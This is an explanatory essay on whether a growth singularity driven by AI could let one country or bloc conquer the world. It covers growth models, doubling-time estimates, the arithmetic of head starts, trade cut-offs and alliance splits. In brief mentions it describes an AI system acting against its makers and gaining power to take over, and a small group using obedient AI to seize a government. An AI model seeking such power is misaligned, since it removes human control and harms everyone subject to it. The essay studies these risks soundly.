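# Whether a growth singularity would let one nation conquer the world, and whether simultaneous singularities would prevent it

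## What the question asks and where it comes from

A growth singularity is a period in which an economy's growth rate keeps rising until some physical or technical limit stops it. No national economy has gone through one. Most writers who think one could happen expect artificial intelligence to cause it, because machines able to do nearly all human work could also build more such machines. A country whose growth began accelerating well before the others' might become strong enough to conquer the rest of the world, though perhaps no country could if several began accelerating at nearly the same time.

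Guive Assadi raises both possibilities in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), a paper he wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. He says a singularity might give one country a large enough advantage to conquer all the others. He adds that several nations might go through singularities "simultaneously or in quick succession", which would keep any one of them from getting overwhelmingly far ahead. He says little more on the point and does not specify how quick the succession would have to be.

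### Why Assadi asks

Assadi's paper is mainly about what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition between states, firms or other actors pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Conquest is a side issue. His historical example of such competition is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights with them over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although early farmers were worse nourished and sicker than the foragers they displaced. Nobody chose this outcome, and Stone Age people had no means of choosing a different one.

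Assadi sees three things that could stop competition from steering the future in this way. A world government could ban practices that bring a military or economic edge but that people do not want. States could coordinate closely enough to hold one another to the same restraint without a common government. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. Any of these might exist and still fail to do the job. But if all three are missing, Assadi sees no way to avoid an evolutionary future, and that gives him a lower bound on its probability:

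P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

The more likely world conquest is, the lower the first factor. For example, a reader who sets the three factors at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 must accept at least a 28% chance of an evolutionary future. If the same reader then decides that conquest is more likely and lowers the first factor to 0.6, the minimum falls to 21%. These numbers are arbitrary, and Assadi offers no estimates of his own. The calculation also assumes that humanity doesn't die out or lose control to its machines first.

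Assadi defines a world government as a body with a monopoly on legitimate force over all of human civilisation, which extends the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state to the whole world. He considers two routes to it. In the first, which is mostly voluntary, national elites hand power to global institutions, gradually or all at once. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that it thinks is building a bomb, but it cannot send troops. If global institutions gained the means to enforce their decisions directly, Assadi would call them a world government. The second route is conquest. He expects that in practice a world government would come about through some mixture of the two.

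An earlier form of the idea appears in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), which used the word "singleton" for any world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government is one kind, and a superintelligent machine that no one can resist would be another. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, was interested in singletons because any of them could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of independent states fails to solve. He thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form, and that a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology was one way it might happen.

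Neither man treats this as plainly good news, though that is a separate question from whether conquest is possible. Bostrom points out that when one state goes bad, others can overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees, but a bad singleton would face none of these checks. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who similarly argues that a global totalitarian government could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone.

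### Four ways to produce a conqueror

Three of the mechanisms that Assadi describes are economic. A singularity is the most dramatic.

A moderate growth acceleration is a shift to a faster but steady growth rate, like the one that made Britain a leading power during the Industrial Revolution. Assadi imagines that a similar shift might take a country from about 15% of world output, roughly the share he gives for China or the United States, to about 95%. For that to happen, the ratio of the country's output to that of all other countries combined would have to rise more than a hundredfold.

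The last economic mechanism doesn't require growth to accelerate. Some countries might stagnate for a long time while their rivals kept growing at ordinary modern rates, and the gap between them would widen slowly. If two economies start at the same size and one doubles every thirty years while the other doesn't grow, the growing one is about ten times larger after a century.

The remaining mechanism is a change in the balance between attack and defence, which could make conquest possible with little or no change in relative wealth. Assadi's example is a reliable way of blocking nuclear missiles. If only one nuclear power had it, that power might use its own weapons to conquer the world. If every country had it, nuclear weapons would give none of them an advantage, and the country with the best conventional forces would be strongest.

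The same balance also determines how much a purely economic lead is worth. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but it has nuclear weapons and a mass of artillery within range of Seoul, and it has far more influence than its economy alone would give it. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says that even if the United States were a thousand times richer than Russia, attacking a country with thousands of nuclear missiles might still be a bad idea. He also says that an alliance is a more realistic candidate for conqueror than a single country.

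### Growth rates and head starts

Under exponential growth, an economy expands by the same percentage every year, so its output always takes the same time to double. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) puts the typical doubling time in recent history at roughly thirty years. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative size stays the same. For example, if American output is eight times British output, it will still be eight times as large after a century of such growth.

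In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. In the simplest case, hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. An economy that needed thirty years for its first doubling would need fifteen for the second and seven and a half for the third. The whole series of doubling times adds up to sixty years, at which point output would be infinite. With a constant thirty-year doubling time, output would only have quadrupled by then. Infinite output is impossible, so some limit must end the acceleration earlier. The level of output at which that happens is the growth ceiling.

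"Quick succession" is hard to define because the same lead in time can mean very different leads in output. A lead in time is how long the follower needs to reach the point where the leader is now. A lead in output is the leader's output divided by the follower's at the same moment. When economies double every thirty years, a country one year ahead has a little over 2% more output. If the leader's output has doubled every month for the past year, a follower one year behind on the same path has about one four-thousandth of the leader's output. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes a related argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It argues that the size of the gap in capabilities matters, and that reaching superintelligence a week early would not in itself bring victory. On this view,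 a China that always stayed nearly level with the United States would be unlikely to lose its standing.

It makes sense to call singularities simultaneous when they begin close enough together that no country gains an overwhelming advantage. Simultaneous singularities then prevent such an advantage by definition, so the substantive questions are how small the gap has to be, whether real countries are likely to be that close, and whether rough equality between them would last. A balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no state can overcome the rest. Assadi suggests that near-simultaneous acceleration might leave the existing balance fundamentally unchanged.

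### Being able to conquer, and conquering

The usual term for an overwhelming advantage, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the definition Forethought quotes, an actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom had AI projects in mind, some possibly quite small, but the definition fits countries equally well.

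A decisive strategic advantage is a high bar. The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage depends on circumstances, since a weapon that would have won the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today, and that dominating the world may take much more than being able to destroy it. The researcher Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes on the relevant chapter, adds that enormous capability does not amount to strategic advantage. All the copies of an AI program might together outproduce humanity, yet nobody could dominate if the copies worked for different owners. Much the same could be true of a rich country whose companies sell their best technology to anyone who pays.

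Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive strategic advantage from using it. In the newsletter essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale objects that an option an actor would never take can hardly count as an advantage. A plague that killed 99% of humanity might tempt a terrorist group, but no democracy would release it. The objection has some merit, but Bostrom's distinction is more useful for a question about countries. A state's weapons, factories and geography determine what it can do, and they remain even if a single election or coup changes the leaders and institutions that decide what it will do.

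Conquest is also different from economic dominance. World conquest means that one state gains control over all the others by force or the threat of it, even if they surrender without fighting. A country can depend on the leader for its machines and medicines without being conquered, as long as it keeps its own army and makes its own laws. Forethought considers how a country might come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm, and deliberately leaves out how other countries might respond militarily. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the RAND economist Sytsma (2026), studies when an early lead in AI reinforces itself until the follower can no longer compete, and its model also leaves out armies. Either kind of dominance could give a country the means for conquest, but it would still have to build the forces and use them.

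Policy analysts are now studying closely related questions. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers what happens if the United States or China builds AGI, broadly AI that matches humans across a wide variety of tasks. It distinguishes a phase in which only one country has AGI from a phase in which both do, which is close to Assadi's pair of cases. It argues that success "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because the state would first have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence.

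### The links in the chain

For a growth singularity to end in world conquest by one country, all of the following have to hold:

1. Growth accelerates enormously in at least one country, and the acceleration runs for long enough before it hits a ceiling.
2. The leader's share of world output rises until the other countries are weak even in combination. That requires them to start late enough, and the leader's know-how to spread slowly enough, that they do not catch up.
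3. The leader turns its output and technology into military superiority.
4. The superiority holds against countries with nuclear weapons, which could otherwise answer an attack by destroying the attacker's cities.
5. Rivals who see this coming fail to stop it while they still can.
6. The leader's government decides to conquer, and has enough control over its own forces to carry the decision out.

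The last condition has an AI version. Assadi notes that an AI system acting against its makers' wishes might end up with the power to take over the world. In that case, no country would have conquered it.

Because every link must hold, the chance of conquest by this path cannot be higher than the chance of the weakest link. If six links each have an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is about 26%. Each estimate must take the earlier links into account because the links are not independent. A country with a thousand times its rivals' output would find the third and fourth links far easier than a country with three times their output, so an estimate for "military superiority" means little without an assumption about the size of the lead.

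Simultaneous singularities would block the second step in this chain of events. They would be less effective against a sudden shift in military advantage from defence to attack, which could give one of several equally rich powers the means to defeat the others. They would also offer little protection to countries without a singularity, since two or three powers with accelerating growth could deter each other and still divide the remaining countries among themselves.

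## How economic growth could accelerate, and where it would stop

A company can expand by buying machines and hiring people, but an economy as a whole cannot buy more people. If the workforce stays the same size, each additional machine adds less than the last, because eventually everyone's hands are full. A simple production function shows the effect:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment), L is labour, and A is productivity, which rises as people find better ways of doing things. Doubling K alone raises output by only 23%, while doubling K and L together doubles it. Rich economies keep growing mainly because research raises A. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) estimates that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of acceleration, even though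 the number of researchers has grown exponentially.

For most of history, more output led to more people. Better harvests fed more children, some of whom grew up to improve the harvest again, and growth slowly accelerated. Davidson dates the end of this loop to about 1880, when people began having fewer children as they grew richer. AI and robots could restore it. People would use output to buy machines that do human work, and those machines would produce more output and do more research, which would make the machines more productive.

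### Constant, rising and hyperbolic growth

If machines can do every job, labour becomes a kind of capital, and the production function simplifies to Y = A × K, where K includes the AI systems and robots. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and capital doesn't wear out, K grows at the rate s × A.

If A is fixed, the economy grows at a fast but constant rate. For example, if a dollar's worth of machinery produces 50 cents of output a year and the economy reinvests a fifth of its output, it grows 10% a year and doubles about every seven years. If it reinvests four-fifths, it doubles about every two years.

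If A improves at a steady pace for reasons unconnected with output, the growth rate rises steadily, but output never becomes infinite. For example, if A improves by 2% a year, growth of 10% becomes about 12% after a decade and 27% after fifty years.

If output also pays for the research that raises A, growth can become hyperbolic. The general equation is dY/dt = k × Y^r. Growth is exponential when r is 1 and hyperbolic when r is greater than 1. With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. With r = 1.3, each takes about four-fifths as long as the last, so an economy whose first doubling took a year would reach infinity in a little over five years.

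New ideas tend to get harder to find, which pushes r down. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) show in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that growth is still hyperbolic if λ/φ + β > 1, where β is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%, and λ/φ is the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when research spending rises by 1%. If the two add up to more than one, reinvesting 1% more output eventually yields more than 1% more output. They take λ/φ to be about 0.32, from American data, so β has to exceed 0.68. Doubling the number of factories, robots and power plants ought to double output, which would make β equal to 1. Shortages of land or minerals would lower β, but they would have to lower it to 0.68 or less to prevent hyperbolic growth.

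### The economists' debate

Davidson calls growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% a year, which means doubling in 2.6 years or less. Part of his case is historical. World output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400, and 3% shortly after 1900, so the growth rate has already risen tenfold twice. His colleague David Roodman fitted these data with a curve that reaches infinity in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign of instability, and wrote for Open Philanthropy that the future might bring an implosion instead of an explosion.

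The economist Robin Hanson sees the same history as a series of steps. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he gives doubling times of 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. Each transition took less time than one doubling in the era before it. In Hanson's 2001 model, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, growth jumps from 4.3% to about 40% a year once machines do most jobs. After such a jump, the growth rate would be steady again.

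The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, thinks 30% growth is very unlikely. He objects to extrapolating from the ratio of modern to ancient growth rates. If ancient growth was 0.03%, the same reasoning would make 300% growth look plausible, and if it was zero, infinite growth. He thinks history shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive to the starting figure, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth in the same way.

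Jones's more important objection is about bottlenecks. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with one combine harvester. Yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of percent, because food became cheap and people spent their money on things that were still hard to produce. If AI makes some tasks nearly free, the same thing could happen again. Suppose that output depends equally on two groups of tasks that cannot easily replace each other:

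Y = (½ × Y₁^ρ + ½ × Y₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

If AI makes Y₁ infinite, its term disappears, and total output settles at a finite multiple of Y₂. Jones calculated that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income per person by only 50%. Davidson used ρ = −½, which he considers a standard value, and found that output would quadruple. In either case the gain happens once and would be far too small to produce the hundredfold shift in relative output that Assadi's 95% scenario requires.

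Explosive growth therefore requires almost complete automation. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion in an earlier model, in which growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. He calls such remaining human tasks weak links.

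In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti used about seventy years of American data to estimate how much weak links would slow growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth in their simulation reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but income doesn't become infinite until around 2060, when machines have taken over the last weak links. Growth in this faster scenario reaches 13% by 2040, according to *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical blog post by Bayesian Investor. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

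Economic data so far show little sign of acceleration. William Nordhaus, another economist, devised several tests for an approaching singularity, such as whether productivity growth was speeding up, and concluded in 2021 that one was not near. Benjamin Jones similarly notes that growth did not accelerate during decades of rapid progress in computing. But these observations are weaker evidence about the future if, as Charles Jones argues, the large gains come only at the end of automation. Benjamin Jones also saw no sign that machine learning was close to taking over general cognitive work, a premise that is now out of date. By August 2026, Binder was reporting in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI systems were producing original proofs of long-standing mathematical problems, and that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code.

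Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections, including regulation, scarce inputs and people's preference for goods made by other people, and found none decisive. They judged widespread automation followed by explosive growth about as likely as not this century. They also showed that growth could exceed 30% without technical progress. They roughly estimated that hardware able to do one worker's job costs about $15,000, and at that price, investing a fifth of output would be enough to reach this rate.

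Much of the disagreement is about whether and how soon machines will be able to do nearly everything. The length of the growth explosion also matters. Benjamin Jones told Davidson that a decade of 30% growth was more plausible than a century of it. A century at that rate would multiply income 250 billion times, but even a decade would make an economy almost fourteen times larger.

### Software can improve faster than factories can multiply

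Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes three ways in which AI could speed up its own progress: writing better AI software, designing better chips, and building more chips with the help of robots. The first requires no new factories, and an AI company can copy a better program to all its computers in far less time than it takes to build a power plant.

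MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the computing power used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms also cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They think a century's worth of technological progress within a decade is likely once AI matches human researchers, even though slow physical experiments would hold back some fields.

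Software progress might slow if hardware did not grow with it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points to two limits, computing power for experiments and data for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that running more copies of an AI is a poor substitute for a more capable one. First-year computer science students, however many there were, probably could not do better research than one outstanding scientist. Economic growth could relieve some of these shortages by paying for more computers and data, a loop that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes in its models.

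The philosopher Toby Ord describes a more basic limit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He argues that each round of improvement takes some time, which he calls the generation time, whereas the equation for hyperbolic growth assumes that every improvement immediately starts producing further improvements. The generation time might be seconds for changes to the software surrounding a model, months for a better training method, and decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips.

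An old thought experiment by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, illustrates Ord's argument. In it, AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. By the end of the fourth year, there have been infinitely many doublings. This result requires the time taken by each generation of computers to shrink towards zero. If a generation always takes at least a week, only about fifty fit into a year. Each one produces a finite gain, so progress can't reach infinity by any particular date.

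Progress could still be superexponential without becoming infinite at a finite date, as when monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on. Ord considers another path quite plausible, in which the growth rate climbs as AI replaces human researchers, settles at a very high constant level when the generation time stops falling, and finally drops as AI approaches some upper limit. In that case the doubling time would have a minimum, which would limit the advantage a given head start could give.

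Conquest depends more on the physical economy, because it requires manufacturing weapons. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast the physical economy could grow. He assumes that machines do all the work, that production methods stay as they were in 2017, and that all output goes into further expansion. Under these assumptions, physical output doubles about once a year. If people consume half of it, the doubling time is 20 months. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output. Building many more factories would add little, since there would be no one to work in them.

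The first doubling would take longer than later ones because the present economy produces too many consumer goods and services, and too few machine tools and robots, for rapid expansion. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double after the arrival of AGI. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Denain and Rivière of the research group Epoch AI looked at the early stage in more detail, leaving out the effect of robots building robots. They report that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand became enormous at the end of 2027, they think annual production of 1.5 to 3 million by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more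 in the West. Production of particular goods has sometimes grown very fast even with human labour. American output of fighter planes rose 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, but this depended on converting existing factories, and an entire economy cannot grow that way.

Binder's one-year doubling time could also be too long, since a robot economy would not keep using methods designed around people. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, he removes offices and other costs of employing humans, chooses cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and brings back some older production methods that needed more labour but less machinery. These changes cut the doubling time to four to eight months without new technology. He calls some of them uncertain, so the one-year figure is a better guide to what known methods allow, though it still depends on complete automation.

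### What would slow growth, and where it would end

Tasks that are hard to automate may limit arms production less than they limit GDP. An economy could have expensive restaurants and a shortage of nurses while its output of steel and drones grew rapidly. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone else could move to the remaining task. That assumes the others can learn it. Moving workers would also not relieve some bottlenecks, such as an experiment that takes years to run.

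Construction delays hold back growth more as growth speeds up. In a simplified model from Part 3, the growth rate g satisfies g = a × e^(−gT), where a is the growth rate without delays and T is the time between producing a machine and putting it to use. If a is 100% a year, output doubles every eight months with no delay, every twelve months with a half-year delay, and every twenty months with a two-year delay. With the two-year delay, even making the machines ten times as productive would only shorten the doubling time to seven or eight months.

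Chip factories could cause a particularly long delay. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* objected that chip production is complex and slow to expand, and might hold everything else back. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy would need, though he had not studied the problem in detail.

Energy is the tightest constraint that Binder found. Growing the economy fourfold with present methods would use up most of the world's oil. Coal would last longer, but burning it would do terrible damage to the climate. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, he calculates that if the economy ran on electricity from today's solar panels, the power sector would need about 1.6 years of its own output to replace itself. He also sketches a future system of thin, short-lived panels that could double every ten days to a month, using technology that nobody has yet deployed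 at scale. Robots and chips have longer supply chains and might not keep up, so this doubling time is a poor guide to how fast the whole economy could grow.

The future solar power system, as designed, would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, compared with the 18 terawatts the world uses today. Iodine is also available from seawater, and other designs could probably avoid caesium. Mining makes up only about 1% of economic output, so even much higher mining costs would slow growth only slightly.

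Regulation might limit growth more effectively than any physical shortage. Benjamin Jones expects displaced workers and the owners of outdated equipment to resist, as they already do at ordinary rates of change. To stop explosive growth everywhere, however, countries would have to agree on restrictions and keep to them. Davidson points out that if only one region allowed full automation, the others would probably either follow or see that region dominate world output. Uneven regulation could therefore stagger the start of explosive growth, which might favour a conqueror.

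Growth on Earth may reach its ceiling after relatively few doublings. Binder's figures imply that covering all land with solar panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 330 times today's power. That is between eight and nine doublings, or less than a decade at one doubling a year. Output could rise further if the economy used energy more efficiently or expanded into space. Ord lists several lower ceilings for AI itself, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data, and progress might stop at any of them.

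### Doubling times compared

The figures below measure different things. Annual growth rates appear as the doubling times they imply.

| Author | What doubles | Doubling time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | World economy in the industrial era | 15 years | Historical |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | US economy | About 28 years in 2075 | Forecast from a simulation |
| Jones and Tonetti, whole economy like computing | US economy | About 6 years in 2040, approaching zero around 2060 | Conditional on much faster automation, eventually complete |
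| Bayesian Investor | Economic output | 2.6 years or less by 2040 | Forecast |
| Benjamin Jones | Economic output | Very unlikely to fall to 2.6 years by 2100 | Forecast |
| Davidson | World output | 2.6 years or less by 2100 is plausible, far from certain | Forecast |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | World output | About even odds of 2.6 years or less by 2100 | Forecast |
| Hanson's 2001 model | Economic output | About 2 years | Conditional on machines doing most jobs |
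| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Industrial output | A few years, perhaps months | Conditional on nearly full automation |
| Denain and Rivière | Yearly production of robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones | 10 to 16 months | Conditional on a surge in demand; people still do the work |
| Binder, 2017 methods | Physical output | About 1 year, or 20 months if people consume half | Conditional on full automation |
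| Binder, Part 3, adapted methods | Physical output | 4 to 8 months | Conditional on full automation |
| Binder, Part 4, future solar power | Energy supply only | 10 days to a month | Conditional on full automation and new technology |

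## How a head start becomes a larger share of world output

If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their outputs stays constant. Superexponential growth increases the leader's output relative to the follower's, even if the follower takes the same path and stays the same number of years behind.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Davidson, who wrote the 2021 report on explosive growth, is also the author of the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the others. He uses the simplest hyperbolic curve:

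Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting output, t is the time in years, and k is a constant that sets how fast growth accelerates. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. Output becomes infinite when k × Y₀ × t reaches 1.

Suppose the leader starts with an output of 1.25, the follower starts with 1, and k is 0.04. The leader's economy initially grows 5% a year and the follower's 4%. The leader's curve becomes infinite after 20 years and the follower's after 25.

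| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Years left on the leader's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 20 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 19 | 25 | 4.17 | 6 | 1 |
| 19.9 | 250 | 4.90 | 51 | 0.1 |

Almost all of the widening happens in the last year. The reason is easier to see if we write the curve in terms of s, the time left before the leader's output would become infinite. The leader's output is then 1/(k × s). The follower is on the same curve but has L more years to go, where L is the lead in time, so its output is 1/(k × (s + L)). Dividing the first by the second gives the lead in output:

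Ratio = (s + L)/s = 1 + L/s

In the example, L is always five years. With 20 years left, the ratio is 1 + 5/20, or 1.25. With a tenth of a year left, it is 1 + 5/0.1, or 51. At either moment, the follower would need five years to reach the leader's current position, but those five years cover much more growth near the end of the curve.

The formula also applies to two countries of equal size that start accelerating at different times. The follower in the example takes five years to grow from 1 to 1.25, so starting 25% larger has the same effect as starting five years earlier.

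A growth ceiling would make the lead temporary. If neither economy could grow beyond 250, the leader would reach that level after 19.9 years and the follower after 24.9, and they would be equal from then on. Before then, the leader would have more than ten times the follower's output for about four and a half years. To keep its advantage longer, the leader would have to use those years to gain something the follower could not get later.

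The result is different if growth speeds up and then settles at a fast but constant rate. Davidson imagines a leader that starts with 50% more output than the follower, which at today's 3% growth puts it 14 years ahead. If both economies eventually double every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, with 128 times the follower's output. But that requires the leader to keep doubling every two years for 14 years. On the hyperbolic curve, an economy whose next doubling will take two years is four years from the singularity, and by the formula its 14-year lead makes it just 4.5 times larger. To be 128 times larger, it would have to be doubling in about three weeks. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology.

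The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's can also grow when output stays finite at every date. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the curve e^(t^n), with n greater than 1, on which the growth rate keeps rising. If the leader is c units of time ahead, the ratio is e^((t+c)^n − t^n). With n = 2 and c = 1, the leader's economy is about 20 times the size of the follower's at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. If n were 1, growth would be exponential and the ratio would stay at e^c.

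All of these calculations assume that both countries follow the same growth curve, but real countries might not. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that authoritarian governments might be able to reinvest more of their output or ignore environmental rules. A modest head start is little advantage against a rival that can keep growing substantially faster at the same level of output. In the first example, a follower with a k of 0.06 instead of 0.04 would catch up with the leader in year 10 and then pull ahead.

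### Why the leader would need half of world output

Under Davidson's equation, if countries neither traded nor copied one another, the economy that was largest at the start would eventually produce almost all of world output. Davidson then considers several objections.

The first is that countries do trade. Countries that trade extensively behave more like one large economy, so the size of the trading bloc determines how fast its members grow. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country gained access to the same AI at the same time, and the others traded among themselves but not with the United States, their combined economy would be three times as large as the American one and would grow faster. To outgrow everyone else combined, a country or bloc must therefore start with more than half of world output.

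A country with a smaller share of world output probably couldn't bargain its way to a majority, because if negotiations failed it would have to go without trade, and its share would shrink towards zero. Davidson adds that keeping everyone's share the same is an obvious and fair way to divide the gains from trade, and that a century of trade has not given the United States a majority.

Davidson thinks a lead in AI might give one country a much larger share of world output. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce a little over 70% of world output. The same increase would give China about two-thirds. Davidson thinks China might pass half of world output if it took the lead in AI, especially if developing superintelligence requires a huge industrial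 build-out. The British comparison shows that such a rise is possible, but it is only a rough guide to AI's effects. Britain's rise took four centuries and still left it far short of a majority, because it started from such a small share.

A bloc of countries could start with a majority of world output. Davidson puts the shares at about 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. These add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if any member left. Its position would be more secure if AI raised its members' output before anyone else's.

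### The cost of cutting off trade

A country with most of the world's output might still depend on the others for essential goods. The equation treats output as a single quantity, but growth requires chips, robots, power stations and much else, and no country makes all of them. Davidson's main example is semiconductors. Without access to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could replace the machines.

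Davidson replies that a country determined to dominate might accept the loss. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could go on to outgrow the rest. It might also use the threat of withdrawing from trade to negotiate a deal that preserved trade but let it pull ahead. Or it could withdraw gradually, so that its growth slowed but its output never fell. Davidson finds this last option especially plausible.

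He also thinks the economy would recover quickly. An economy that steadily doubled every year could recover from shrinking to a third of its size in about 19 months, and one that doubled every week could do so in less than two weeks. These estimates are too optimistic if the growth rate rises with the economy's size, as it does in his own equation, because the smaller economy would also grow more slowly. In that case, an economy that had been about to double in a year would need four years to recover from the same loss.

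The reply also depends on both sides losing the same share of their output. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of it, while the others lost only half of theirs, the two sides would be level. Which side lost more would depend on who controlled the goods that were hardest to replace. A company outside the United States currently controls one such good, chip-printing machines.

Davidson is more persuaded by the objection that other countries might keep up by copying the leader's technology. He is least sure about this point, and his conclusion depends on it.

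### Would a winning bloc split?

The last objection is about what would happen after a bloc had won. If a hundred people each controlled 1% of the economy, 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer not to form the first bloc, since most of them would eventually lose.

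Davidson suggests several reasons a bloc might go ahead anyway. Its members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might use AI to make binding promises not to split again. They might share an ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, that no smaller group among them could use to justify excluding the rest. If a single country outgrew the world, its government could stop any part from breaking away. He finds the last two most convincing.

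The argument about government is strong for a single country, but it does not apply to an alliance of sovereign states. By Davidson's figures, the United States produces almost exactly half of the American-led bloc's output. Once the bloc had outgrown the rest of the world, a small further gain would let the United States outgrow its allies. They would have good reason to ask for guarantees in advance, and a shared belief in democracy might not satisfy them.

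Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country, whether the United States or China, could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. He doubts that an American government would ordinarily do this, because it would have to block profitable sales by its own companies and many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies. The government might do it if a small group seized power in a coup and used obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their existing export controls on AI chips. He is unsure whether the United States or a bloc it led would exceed 90% of world output.

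### Sunlight and other unclaimed resources

Davidson's other route to dominance is to take resources that nobody owns yet, such as the high seas, unpatented inventions and, by far the largest, sunlight in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If raw materials allowed, using all of the sun's energy could raise output by a factor of about a billion, or roughly thirty doublings.

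This would not necessarily make the leader's share larger. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if the others realised that a larger share would let it dominate them. For its share to rise, the competition for space would have to favour whoever arrived first. One reason it might, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, is that a latecomer would have to lift everything out of the Earth's gravity, which would put it at a disadvantage to an industry already established in space. Davidson considers a winner-takes-all race plausible but does not try to settle the matter.

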